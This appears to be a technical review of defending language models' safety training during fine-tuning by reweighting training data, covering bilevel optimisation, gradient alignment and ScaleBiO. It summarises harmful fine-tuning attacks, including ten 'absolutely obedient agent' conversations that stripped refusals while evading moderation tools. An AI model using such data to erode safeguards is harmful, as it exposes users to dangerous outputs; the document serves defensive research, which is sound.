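# Reweighting Training Data to Preserve a Model's Safety During Fine-Tuning

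## Why fine-tuning on mixed data can weaken a model's safety

Data reweighting is a way to train a language model on data of uneven quality. The developer gives some training examples more influence than others, based on how training on each one changes the model's error on a small set of trusted examples. One use is to protect a model's safety training. Companies train their chat models to refuse requests for things like bomb-making instructions or malware, but later training on other data can erode those refusals, sometimes after only ten examples.

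### Safety training, fine-tuning and LoRA

In pre-training, a developer adjusts a large language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next word or word-fragment well across an enormous body of writing. Safety training, which much of the literature calls alignment, comes afterwards. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model to reproduce good answers, including refusals, to curated requests. Then they train it on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the developer rewards the model for producing the kind they favour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same aim but doesn't use reinforcement learning.

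Supervised fine-tuning is also how most users adapt a finished model to a job of their own. Write θ for the parameters of the safety-trained model. Given *m* examples, each with a system prompt $s_i$ (the standing instructions), a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

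Each term is the loss on one example, and it is small when the model gives the target answer a high probability. No term penalizes the model for losing its habit of refusing harmful requests. Losing that habit does not raise the loss if the data contain no harmful requests, and it lowers the loss if they contain harmful requests with compliant answers.

Many developers fine-tune a model without changing every parameter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weight matrices as they are and adds to each the product of two much narrower matrices, which are the only parts trained. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) used LoRA to train between 3.4 and 6.4 million parameters, or 0.24% to 0.41% of each model. Training so few parameters takes less computation, but it can still weaken a model's safety, as several of the results below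 show.

### The first demonstrations

The usual starting point is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned two models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on three kinds of data: openly harmful question-and-answer pairs, ten hand-written conversations in which the model plays an "absolutely obedient agent" but produces nothing toxic, and ordinary instruction datasets. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions they had written, in 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst rating.

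In the conference version of the paper, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than 20 cents. The same ten examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0% in five update steps, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%. The obedient-agent conversations raised the rate to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2, and none of the moderation systems the team tried flagged those conversations.

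Ordinary data also weakened safety, though less. One pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions, raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% in Llama-2. These results are a difficulty for any method that sorts good training data from bad, because neither dataset contains obviously bad data.

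### Measuring safety and usefulness together

Later work mostly uses two measures of harm. The harmful score is the percentage of a model's answers to test prompts that a moderation model, a classifier for unsafe text, labels unsafe. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answers harmfully. A moderation model often judges these answers too, so the two measures can be the same.

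The method of judging answers strongly affects the measured loss of safety. Paramkusham counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, and at first found that training on legal text gave Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model an attack success rate of 0.70. Most of the apparent successes were refusals that the phrase list missed because they used curly apostrophes, and the corrected rate was 0.10. The choice of test prompts can change the result nearly as much. After plain fine-tuning on harmful data, the models that Goel and colleagues studied had an average harmful score of 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.31 on another. Comparisons within a paper are therefore much more informative than comparisons between papers.

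Researchers also need to measure usefulness alongside safety, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, and so does a safe model that has learned nothing from fine-tuning. For tasks with right answers, the usefulness measure is task accuracy, the percentage of questions held back from training that the model answers correctly. For open-ended writing, it is often the win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's.

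### The problem in recent models

In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) show what happens as the share of harmful data in a useful dataset grows. The paper proposes a defence, the Bayesian Data Scheduler, but the relevant results here are for a model fine-tuned without any defence. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama2-7B with LoRA on 1,000 examples, most of them from SST2, a task of classifying sentences as positive or negative. They replaced a growing fraction of the examples, called the harmful ratio, with unsafe ones from BeaverTails, a public dataset.

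| Harmful ratio | Harmful score (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 81.5 |
| 0.05 | 21.9 | 91.7 |
| 0.10 | 33.7 | 93.1 |
| 0.15 | 49.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.20 | 61.7 | 92.9 |

Fifty harmful examples in a thousand made more than a fifth of the model's answers unsafe. Accuracy on the task also rose, so a developer who measured only that would have seen an improvement. Hu and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training had made the model less able to adapt, and that the harmful examples made it more adaptable again. They may be right, but the results in the table aren't enough to confirm it.

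At a fixed ratio of harmful data, the damage depends on the rest of the mixture and on the model. With one example in ten harmful, the same baseline reached a harmful score of 14.8 when the useful data were school maths problems and 40.7 when they were general instructions. On SST2, Google's Gemma2-9B reached 64.3, while Alibaba's Qwen2-7B reached 25.5. Newer models also remain vulnerable to cruder attacks. Goel and colleagues used plain fine-tuning to train five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmful examples for 20 epochs (passes over the data). Attack success rates rose from between 0.3% and 8.7% to near 97% for all five.

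Fine-tuning on purely benign data can also weaken a model's safety, even though it left the harmful score at only 1.3 in the top row of the table. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, with no harmful data, at two learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each update step). Raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 substantially increased the loss of safety in all three models on most tasks. It also generally improved task accuracy, so a developer who tunes the learning rate for the task alone will tend to choose the more harmful setting. Hu and colleagues had used a lower rate, 0.00001. An earlier group had concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model through task-specific training, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had tested cautious learning rates on models that started with strong safety.

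The choice of task also mattered, though its effect was hard to predict. At the higher learning rate, Llama3-8B had an attack success rate of 31.0% after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 15.5% after MATH, another maths set, and 14.0% after translation. For Qwen2.5-7B the order of the two maths sets was reversed, with GSM8K giving the lowest rate of the seven tasks (15.6%) and MATH the highest (21.1%). Mistral-7B ended between 67.5% and 90.3%, but it was already weak before fine-tuning, with a rate of 65.5% on one of the three benchmarks, compared with 12.8% for Llama3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5.

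### Why so little data does so much

Researchers have not settled on why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. Qi and colleagues proposed two possible explanations for why this happens even with benign data. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old. The other is a tension between being helpful and being harmless, so that training for one weakens the other. Other researchers blame poorly chosen training settings. A popular explanation is gradient conflict. The gradient of an example's loss gives the direction in which moving the parameters changes that loss fastest, and on this account a minority of benign examples happen to push the parameters in directions that undo the model's refusals.

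The gradient account matters here because reweighting typically reduces the influence of examples that push the model away from safe behavior. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) challenge this account in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on only 100 benign examples and saw attack success rates of up to 85.7%. Safety collapsed to a comparable degree whether they picked the 100 examples for high conflict, for low conflict or at random. They propose that the model still registers a harmful request as one to refuse, but that this signal no longer controls the output. In the model's internal state, evidence for refusal still built up across the layers after fine-tuning, but evidence for compliance rose earlier and higher. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the attack success rate without retraining, and a few safety examples brought refusals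 back.

If Guo and colleagues are right, shifting weight among benign examples will not help much alone, but putting a little weight on safety examples might help a lot. Their result does not always hold, since Hu and colleagues trained on 1,000 benign examples with almost no loss of safety. LoRA may explain part of the difference, because Guo and colleagues found that it reduces the early collapse in safety, though less as the fine-tuning data grow.

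### Weights, and the alternatives to them

A data source is a named dataset, or a group of examples, that receives one shared weight. With *K* sources and an average loss $L_k(\theta)$ on source *k*, a developer who uses source weights minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k L_k(\theta), \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k = 1$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the share of the training loss, or equally of the training samples, that goes to source *k*. An example weight does the same job for a single example. Source weights are few and so easier to estimate, but they cannot separate one poisoned example from its good neighbours in the same dataset. Example weights can, at the price of having thousands of them to set. The difference also affects how to read the evidence: most direct tests of safety have used example weights, while the leading work on source weights measured general skills.

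Both kinds of weight depend on a trusted validation set, a small set of examples that the developer believes to be correct and safe. The developer favours data that lowers the loss on this set when used in training. Researchers also call it the safe, alignment, meta or reference set. Hu and colleagues used 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

Deleting suspect data is similar to reweighting but cruder, and it works only as well as the detector. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 21 of the 100 harmful answers in one of the training sets that Qi and colleagues built. Another method is to add safety data, which means including refusals in the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 such examples with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. A third method, restricting parameter changes, usually means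 adding a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from the original's. Goel and colleagues point out that a weak penalty fails to protect the model, while a strong one stops it from learning the task. Reweighting keeps the data and doesn't restrict parameter changes, but adjusts how much each part of the data influences training.

Reweighting can also trade task performance for safety. In one variant of their method, Hu and colleagues let each example's weight fall without requiring the weights to sum to a fixed total. The weights of benign and harmful examples then fell together. The model stayed safe because it was effectively training on nothing, and it did poorly at the task. Requiring the weights to sum to one prevents this, because lowering the weight of some examples raises the weight of others.

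### Three situations that call for different weights

How well reweighting can preserve safety depends on who is training the model and on what data. In the first situation, a provider fine-tunes its own model on data a customer uploads. A 2024 Stanford HAI policy brief listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered customers some means of fine-tuning or had announced plans to. The customer may be an attacker who controls what the upload contains and how much of it is harmful, while the provider controls the training procedure and can keep its own trusted validation set. The upload usually arrives as a single file. A source weight would apply equally to every example in that file, so the provider needs example weights to reduce the influence of only the harmful ones.

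Source weights are more useful to a developer who combines public datasets. These datasets are named and have separate origins. Even if no contributor is hostile, the likely problem is that one dataset is noisier or weakens the model's refusals more than the others.

The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuning on a benign specialist dataset, such as medical questions, is less dangerous. Paramkusham trained three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, legal and financial data. In the two models with working refusals, attack success rates rose by 0.033 on average. The largest rise was in Google's Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training, from 0.015 to 0.118. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the test requests even before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could not fall.

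These rises look small beside those in *DataRx*, even though Paramkusham used the same high learning rate of 0.0002. The models and the scoring differ, and so does the placement of LoRA. Paramkusham adapted only the attention layers, which pass information between words, whereas Zhang and colleagues adapted every linear layer. Guo and colleagues found the sharpest change after benign training in the late layers of the other main component, the MLP blocks. This is consistent with smaller rises when only the attention layers are adapted, but none of these studies tested that explanation. Source weighting has no effect on a single benign dataset, because the dataset's weight is one whatever the validation set contains. The developer would have to add a second source, such as safety data, for the weights to matter.

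## How a validation set determines the weights

A developer with two or more sources could choose the weights by fine-tuning a model at each of several settings and keeping the one with the lowest loss on the trusted validation set. Each setting requires a full training run, and the number of settings multiplies with each added source. Gradient-based methods avoid this search by estimating how the validation loss would change if one source had slightly more weight, then shifting the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

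### The bilevel problem

Let $p_k$ be the weight of source *k*. (This is the $\alpha_k$ of the previous section, with a new letter because *a* will soon stand for something else.) As before, θ stands for the model's parameters and $L_k(\theta)$ for the average loss on source *k*. Let $L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$ be the average loss on the trusted validation set. The developer wants to solve

$$\min_{p}\; L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*(p)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(p) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k L_k(\theta)$$

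with every $p_k \ge 0$ and the weights summing to one. Here $\theta^*(p)$ is the set of parameters that training would reach under the weights *p* if it ran until the weighted loss could fall no further. Researchers call the problem bilevel because one minimisation sits inside another. The inner one trains the model, and the outer one chooses the weights. In this formulation the validation examples influence the model only through the weights.

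*Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* (Fan, Grangier and Ablin, 2024) shows that the bilevel problem is easy to solve when the validation data are themselves a mixture of the sources, because the proportions of that mixture are the optimal weights. Training on the sources in those proportions minimises the validation loss directly, so no other weights can produce a model with a lower validation loss.

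If the validation set contains only refusals and one of the sources contains refusals of the same kind, then one solution is to put all the weight on that source and none on the useful task data. A better solver would not fix this, because it follows from the objective. A later section discusses adding a task objective.

To improve the weights step by step, the developer needs the hypergradient, the derivative of the validation loss with respect to the weights, taken through training. At the trained parameters the weighted gradients of the sources cancel out, so $\sum_k p_k \nabla L_k(\theta^*) = 0$. A small increase in $p_i$ upsets this balance, and the parameters move until they restore it. Differentiating the balance condition with respect to $p_i$ gives the movement:

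$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial p_i} = -H^{-1}\nabla L_i(\theta^*), \qquad H = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \nabla^2 L_k(\theta^*)$$

The matrix *H*, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the weighted loss, which measure how sharply it curves in each direction. The chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_i} L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*(p)) = -\nabla L_i(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*)$$

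*A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) derives this formula for losses shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, a shape that a language model's loss does not have. The formula also requires far too much memory and computation for large models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and the developer would have to train the model to completion before each change to the data weights.

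### The one-step approximation

A much cheaper estimate replaces the whole of training with one step. Starting from the current parameters θ, a gradient step of size η on the weighted loss leads to

$$\theta'(p) = \theta - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \nabla L_k(\theta)$$

If η is small, the validation loss after the step is close to its first-order expansion:

$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta'(p)) \approx L_{\text{val}}(\theta) - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k a_k, \qquad a_k = \nabla L_k(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$$

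The derivative with respect to $p_i$ is therefore $-\eta a_i$, where $a_i$ is the gradient alignment of source *i*, the dot product of its training gradient and the validation gradient. A small step on that source lowers the validation loss if $a_i$ is positive and raises it if $a_i$ is negative. The exact hypergradient contains the same two gradients, but it has $H^{-1}$ between them instead of the scalar $\eta$, and it evaluates them at the end of training instead of at the current parameters.

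A dot product depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction. A source on which the model still makes large errors can therefore have a higher alignment than one whose gradient is closer in direction to the validation gradient.

### From alignments to weights

A plain gradient step on the weights could make some of them negative, or make them sum to something other than one. A common remedy is to give each source an unrestricted number $z_i$, called a logit, and to compute the weights with the softmax function:

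$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Raising $z_i$ raises $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other weight $p_j$ at the rate $p_i p_j$. Combining these rates with the one-step derivative shows how fast the validation loss falls as $z_i$ rises:

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial z_i} \approx \eta\Big(a_i p_i(1-p_i) - \sum_{j \ne i} a_j p_i p_j\Big) = \eta\, p_i\,(a_i - \bar a), \qquad \bar a = \sum_{j} p_j a_j$$

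Gradient descent therefore adds $c\,p_i(a_i - \bar a)$ to each source's logit, where the constant *c* combines η with the step size for the logits. A logit rises only if its source lowers the validation loss more than the current mixture does on average.

In this example, three sources start with equal weights: useful task data, safety data, and a source that contains harmful examples. The validation set tests only safety, and *c* is 3.

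| Source | Alignment | Starting weight | Change in logit | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.2 | 0.33 | +0.03 | 0.29 |
| Safety | 0.9 | 0.33 | +0.73 | 0.58 |
| Tainted | −0.6 | 0.33 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

The task source loses weight even though training on it helps safety. At this first step it helps slightly more than average (the mean alignment is 0.17), so its logit rises a little. But the safety source's logit rises much more, and because the weights must sum to one, the weights of the other two sources fall. With a step a tenth as large, the task weight would have risen slightly, to 0.334.

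By the next step, the task source does help less than average, because the safety source now makes up most of the mixture and lifts the mean alignment to 0.50. If the alignments stayed the same, the weights for task, safety and tainted data would be 0.15, 0.79 and 0.06 after the second step, and 0.08, 0.88 and 0.03 after the third. In a real run the alignments would change. The validation gradient tends to shrink as the model gets better at the validation examples, which would slow the shift toward safety data. Still, the calculation does not keep the task data's weight from falling, because it does not measure how useful those data are for the task.

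Fan and colleagues use a closely related rule called mirror descent, which multiplies each weight by the exponential of its alignment times a step size, then rescales the weights to sum to one. With a matching step size, the first step produces the same weights as the table. After that the two rules diverge, because the softmax rule multiplies each change in a logit by $p_i$, so small weights change slowly in either direction. The tainted source's weight would be 0.04 after two steps of mirror descent, compared with 0.06 under softmax. The paper's pseudocode has a minus sign in the exponent that would reward the least helpful sources, so implementations should follow the paper's derivation instead.

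### Weighting examples during training

The online form of this method, which sets the weights in the course of a single training run, goes back to Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*. They weighted single examples, not sources, and they tested image classifiers. Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples and a batch of validation examples.
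2. Set the weight of every training example in the batch to zero and take a trial step. The parameters don't move, but the software keeps track of how they would move if any weight rose.
3. Compute the validation loss after the trial step and differentiate it with respect to each weight. The result is proportional to minus the example's gradient alignment.
4. Give a weight of zero to every example with a negative alignment, and rescale the other weights to sum to one.
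5. Take the real step from the original parameters, using these weights.

If the three sources above were three examples in one batch, this rule would give them weights of 0.18, 0.82 and 0. It removes the tainted example at once, whereas softmax only shrinks its weight. The weights start from zero again at the next batch. The extra passes through the network make training take about three times as long.

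Ren and colleagues also show that, in a simple layered network, the alignment between one training example and one validation example is a sum over the layers. Each layer contributes the similarity between the two examples' inputs to that layer, multiplied by the similarity between the gradients that come back to it. A training example gains weight when the network represents it and learns from it in much the same way as the validation examples. A training example that resembles nothing in the validation set has an alignment near zero, whatever its quality.

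The researchers first tested reweighting on class imbalance by training a small network to tell handwritten fours from nines on 5,000 images, the large majority of them nines. The validation set had five images of each digit. When nines outnumbered fours 200 to 1, the error rate rose by only around 2%, while standard remedies, such as sampling the rare class more often, did far worse. *Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Patil, Boardley and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a small replication, reweighting also beat ordinary training on imbalanced photographs.

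The tests of label noise are closer to the problem of harmful examples hidden in useful data. These tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with 40% label noise. Under uniform noise, a wrong label could be any other class, and the clean validation set had 1,000 images. Under background noise, every wrong label was the same "background" class, and the validation set had ten clean images per class. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The networks differed between the two kinds of noise, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

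| Method | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Clean images only | 46.6 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on clean images | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Learned weights | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, random weights did almost as well as learned ones, so most of the improvement there can't have come from identifying the mislabelled examples. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights keep the network from memorising its training data, which is enough when the wrong labels are spread evenly across classes. With background noise, where the wrong labels all fall in one class, random weights scored 17 points lower than learned ones on CIFAR-10. Harmful examples in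 a fine-tuning set are more like background noise, since they all push the model towards compliance.

The clean images were also useful as ordinary training data. On CIFAR-10 with background noise, stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the 100 clean images reached 85.2% accuracy, only 1.5 points below learned weights. The gap on CIFAR-100 was 4.1 points. A developer with trusted safety examples can likewise train on them directly, which is called safety replay, or use them to set weights.

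It may be best to use some trusted examples to set the weights and train on the rest. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) tested this in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* by weighting training examples for reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. For each number of trusted science, maths and coding examples they tried, using 250 to set the weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them.

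The validation set in Ren and colleagues' method could be very small. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped to a single class, using only 15 clean images in total lowered accuracy by about 2%, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Fine-tuning on the clean images needed around 1,000 of them to match the method's accuracy. These numbers may not apply to safety, because a handful of photographs covers ten classes of object much better than a handful of prompts covers all the requests a model should refuse.

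Ren and colleagues prove that the validation loss never rises if the step size is small enough and each step uses the whole validation set. The proof covers only the validation loss, so it does not guarantee that the weights will single out the bad examples.

### When clean and noisy examples separate

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out conditions under which the weights do single them out. They analyse a version of the method in which example weights carry over from one step to the next and stay between zero and one. Their model is a very wide neural network that sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and its predictions all start at zero. Write $u_i$ for the prediction on example *i* minus its label. The weight of training example *i* then changes roughly in proportion to

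$$u_i \sum_{j} K(x_i, x_j)\, u_j$$

where *j* runs over the clean validation examples. $K(x_i, x_j)$ measures how similar the two inputs are to the network, as the dot product of the gradients of its output on each. The expression is gradient alignment again, split into a part that depends on the inputs and a part that depends on the errors.

The main theorem assumes that *K* is positive for any two inputs that truly belong to the same class and negative for any two that don't. At the start, every $u$ is minus the label. For a correctly labelled training example, a validation example of the same class contributes a positive term because the labels match and *K* is positive. A validation example of the other class also contributes a positive term, because the labels have opposite signs and *K* is negative. For a mislabelled training example, every term is negative because the label's sign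 is flipped.

Training therefore goes through three phases. In the alignment phase, the weights of the clean examples rise to one and those of the noisy examples fall to zero. This takes fewer steps when the validation set is larger, when the two classes are further apart in similarity, or when each step changes the weights more. In the filtering phase, the weights of the noisy examples stay at zero while the model learns from the clean ones, until it fits the validation set almost perfectly. In the third phase, the errors $u_j$ are close to zero, and so is the whole sum. Small approximation errors now outweigh the sum, so the theorem no longer guarantees that noisy examples keep a weight of zero. When the researchers trained a small network on two classes of handwritten digits, the weights of the noisy examples drifted slightly above zero late in training.

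Zhang, Holtz and colleagues show that the similarity condition can be looser. Same-class pairs need only be more similar than cross-class pairs by a clear margin, provided the errors on the validation set roughly average out to zero. They also built a simpler method on the same idea, which compares the network's internal features directly, without differentiating through a trial step. Using 2,000 clean images, it reached 73.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when 40% of the labels had been switched to a related class, compared with 61.7% for the best earlier method in their comparison. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomly wrong, it did no better than earlier methods.

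No one has proved a result like this for language models, but the mechanism suggests two possible problems for preserving safety. First, the method needs the gradients of harmful examples to oppose those of the validation examples. This is probably true when a harmful request with a compliant answer is compared with a similar request with a refusal, but it may not be true of the benign datasets that weakened refusals in the earlier studies. Second, a safety-trained model may already give the refusals in the validation set a high probability before fine-tuning starts. In that case, the validation gradient starts out small and provides little information for setting the weights until the training data have begun to damage the model's safety.

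### What a single step misses

The one-step approximation drops the matrix $H^{-1}$, which can change which source looks better. Suppose source A's gradient agrees with the validation gradient in a direction where the weighted loss has a high curvature of 10, and this adds 1 to their dot product. Source B's gradient agrees with the validation gradient in a nearly flat direction, with a curvature of 0.1, and this adds only 0.1. A looks ten times as helpful as B when judged by the dot product alone. The exact formula divides each contribution by the curvature, which leaves 0.1 for A and 1 for B.

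The reversal happens because the rest of the data soon pull the parameters back in the steep direction, so extra weight on A has little lasting effect. Nothing pulls them back in the flat direction, so small pushes from B add up over thousands of steps. Because *H* is a weighted sum over all the sources, the value of one source depends on what else is in the mixture. Two sources that teach the same thing can both have high alignments, although a model trained on one would gain little from the other.

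Recomputing the alignments during training corrects part of this, since they reflect what the model has learned so far. But a source that weakens refusals slightly at each step may have an alignment close to zero for much of the run, and the weights will change only after the damage appears in the validation gradient.

Researchers first noticed the problem with looking only a few steps ahead in methods that tune the learning rate. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) found that these methods chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small, even when they looked 100 steps ahead. A small rate lowers the loss immediately by reducing random fluctuations in steep directions, but it slows progress in flat directions, which matters more over a full run. Ren and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on this study, cite it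 as a reason to rescale the weights in each batch to sum to one. Without rescaling, the total weight would act as a learning rate, and a method that looks only one step ahead might set it too low.

Changing the weights and the parameters at the same time causes another problem, even with the exact $H^{-1}$. Ivanova and Ablin show that when the weights move much faster than the parameters, the method tends to put all the weight on very few examples. In the simplest case, where every example has the same curvature and the parameters hardly move, only the examples with the highest alignment keep any weight. The weights in the three-source example were also becoming concentrated in this way.

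They also trained a linear classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, 90% of them mislabelled. When the step size for the images' weights was between 0.1 and 100 times the step size for the classifier's parameters, the method found the 800 correctly labelled images and came close to the accuracy of a model trained on those alone. With much smaller ratios, the weights had barely moved by the end of training, and accuracy stayed around 10%, no better than guessing. With much larger ratios, a few images took nearly all the weight and accuracy fell. A ratio of 0.1 was well clear of this problem but took about a thousand times as long as a ratio of 100.

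Driss and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on longer horizons for setting data weights, though they did not test safety. They divide a training run into segments and differentiate through every step of a segment. Their example weights worked well with one to twenty segments per run. On a reward model with half a billion parameters, trained on about 155,000 human preferences, the weights cut the test loss on science, maths and coding questions from 0.663 to 0.557. Performance was significantly worse when each segment held only one or a few steps, which they think may partly explain why earlier attempts at reweighting had disappointing results.

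Looking further ahead also takes more computation. In a comparison on 30,000 preferences, the method that looks further ahead gave the best loss for the computation used only when it could adjust the weights over at least four complete training runs, whereas the one-step method can set them in a single run.

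## Algorithms that learn source weights for large language models

Estimating the exact hypergradient would avoid the errors of looking only one step ahead, but its formula contains the inverse of the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives. Researchers have learned source weights for models with up to 32 billion parameters without computing second derivatives. Their tests measured conversation, mathematics and similar skills, but not safety.

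### Why second derivatives are expensive

The formula needs second derivatives because they determine how far the trained parameters move when a source's weight changes. A developer can avoid storing *H* by solving $Hv = \nabla L_{\text{val}}$ for the vector *v*. The hypergradient for source *i* is then $-\nabla L_i \cdot v$. Software can compute the product of *H* with any vector by differentiating a gradient, and an iterative solver can find *v* from a series of such products. But each product takes more memory than an ordinary gradient, and the solver needs several of them for every change to the data weights. The other standard approach is to differentiate back through the steps of the training run, as Driss and colleagues did, which requires storing or recomputing the model's state at each step.

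In *ScaleBiO*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the model sizes in ten earlier papers on bilevel methods and found none above 1.5 billion parameters. In their tests on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, SOBA, a bilevel method that relies on products with the Hessian, ran out of memory on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### The penalty method

ScaleBiO needs only ordinary gradients. It keeps two copies of the model, with parameters *u* and *w*, and compares them. Write the weighted training loss as $L_{\text{tr}}(p, \theta) = \sum_k p_k L_k(\theta)$. The bilevel problem requires the model to be fully trained under the weights *p*, and Pan and colleagues turn that requirement into an equation:

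$$L_{\text{tr}}(p, w) - \min_u L_{\text{tr}}(p, u) = 0$$

The left side can't be negative, and it is zero only when *w* fits the weighted training data as well as any parameters could. Instead of enforcing the equation exactly, the method charges a penalty for breaking it:

$$\min_{p,\,w}\; \max_{u}\;\; L_{\text{val}}(w) + \gamma\,\big[L_{\text{tr}}(p, w) - L_{\text{tr}}(p, u)\big]$$

The penalty coefficient γ is a large positive number. Because *u* appears only with a minus sign, maximising over *u* means training that copy on the weighted data. The copy *w* trains on both the weighted data and the validation set, with the weighted data counting γ times as much.

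The difference between the two copies contains the information that the Hessian would have supplied. Suppose both have finished training. The weighted training gradient is zero at *u*, while at *w* it has to balance the validation gradient, so $\gamma \nabla L_{\text{tr}}(p, w) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}(w)$. When γ is large the copies are close together, and expanding around *u* gives

$$w - u \approx -\frac{1}{\gamma} H^{-1} \nabla L_{\text{val}}(u), \qquad \gamma\,\big[L_i(u) - L_i(w)\big] \approx \nabla L_i(u)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L_{\text{val}}(u)$$

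The last expression is the exact hypergradient with its sign reversed. The developer can therefore estimate it by measuring the loss of each source under both copies, subtracting, and multiplying by γ. Pan and colleagues show that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/γ, under assumptions discussed below.

With softmax weights, the logit update has the same form as in the one-step method. Let $d_i = L_i(u) - L_i(w)$ be the amount by which source *i*'s loss is lower under the copy that has also trained on validation data. A gradient step raises the logit $z_i$ in proportion to $\gamma\,p_i\,(d_i - \bar d)$, where $\bar d$ is the weighted average of the $d_i$.

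For example, suppose the three sources from before have equal weights and the validation set consists of refusals. The safety source's loss might be 1.50 under *u* and 1.42 under *w*, the task source's 0.90 and 0.89, and the tainted source's 1.10 and 1.20, giving differences of 0.08, 0.01 and −0.10. Learning to refuse has made the safety data easier to predict and the harmful answers harder to predict, so the safety source gains weight and the tainted source loses it.

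### ScaleBiO step by step

The method doesn't wait for either copy to finish training. Each iteration has a setup step and three updates:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of validation examples. Pick at random one block of parameters in *u* and, independently, one block in *w*.
2. Update the chosen block of *u* to reduce the weighted training loss.
3. Update the chosen block of *w* to reduce the validation loss plus γ times the weighted training loss.
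4. Update the logits, using the difference between the two copies' losses on the training batch.

Updating one block at a time saves memory because the optimiser stores running averages only for the block being updated. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two such averages for every parameter it is training. For all the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model, these would take 128 gigabytes per copy of the model even at 16-bit precision, and ScaleBiO has two copies. Pan and colleagues report that memory use grows with model size in the same way as for ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters.

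The process outputs a weight for each source. The developer then draws a new training set in which each source's share equals its weight, and fine-tunes the original model on it. In the largest conversation experiment, the researchers learned the weights by making three passes over 3,000 examples from each of 18 sources, with γ set to 100. They then sampled 10,000 examples by those weights and trained the final model on them for one pass. The final model does not train on the validation set, although *w* does. SEAL, which weights single examples and is described in a later section, also uses a penalty of this kind.

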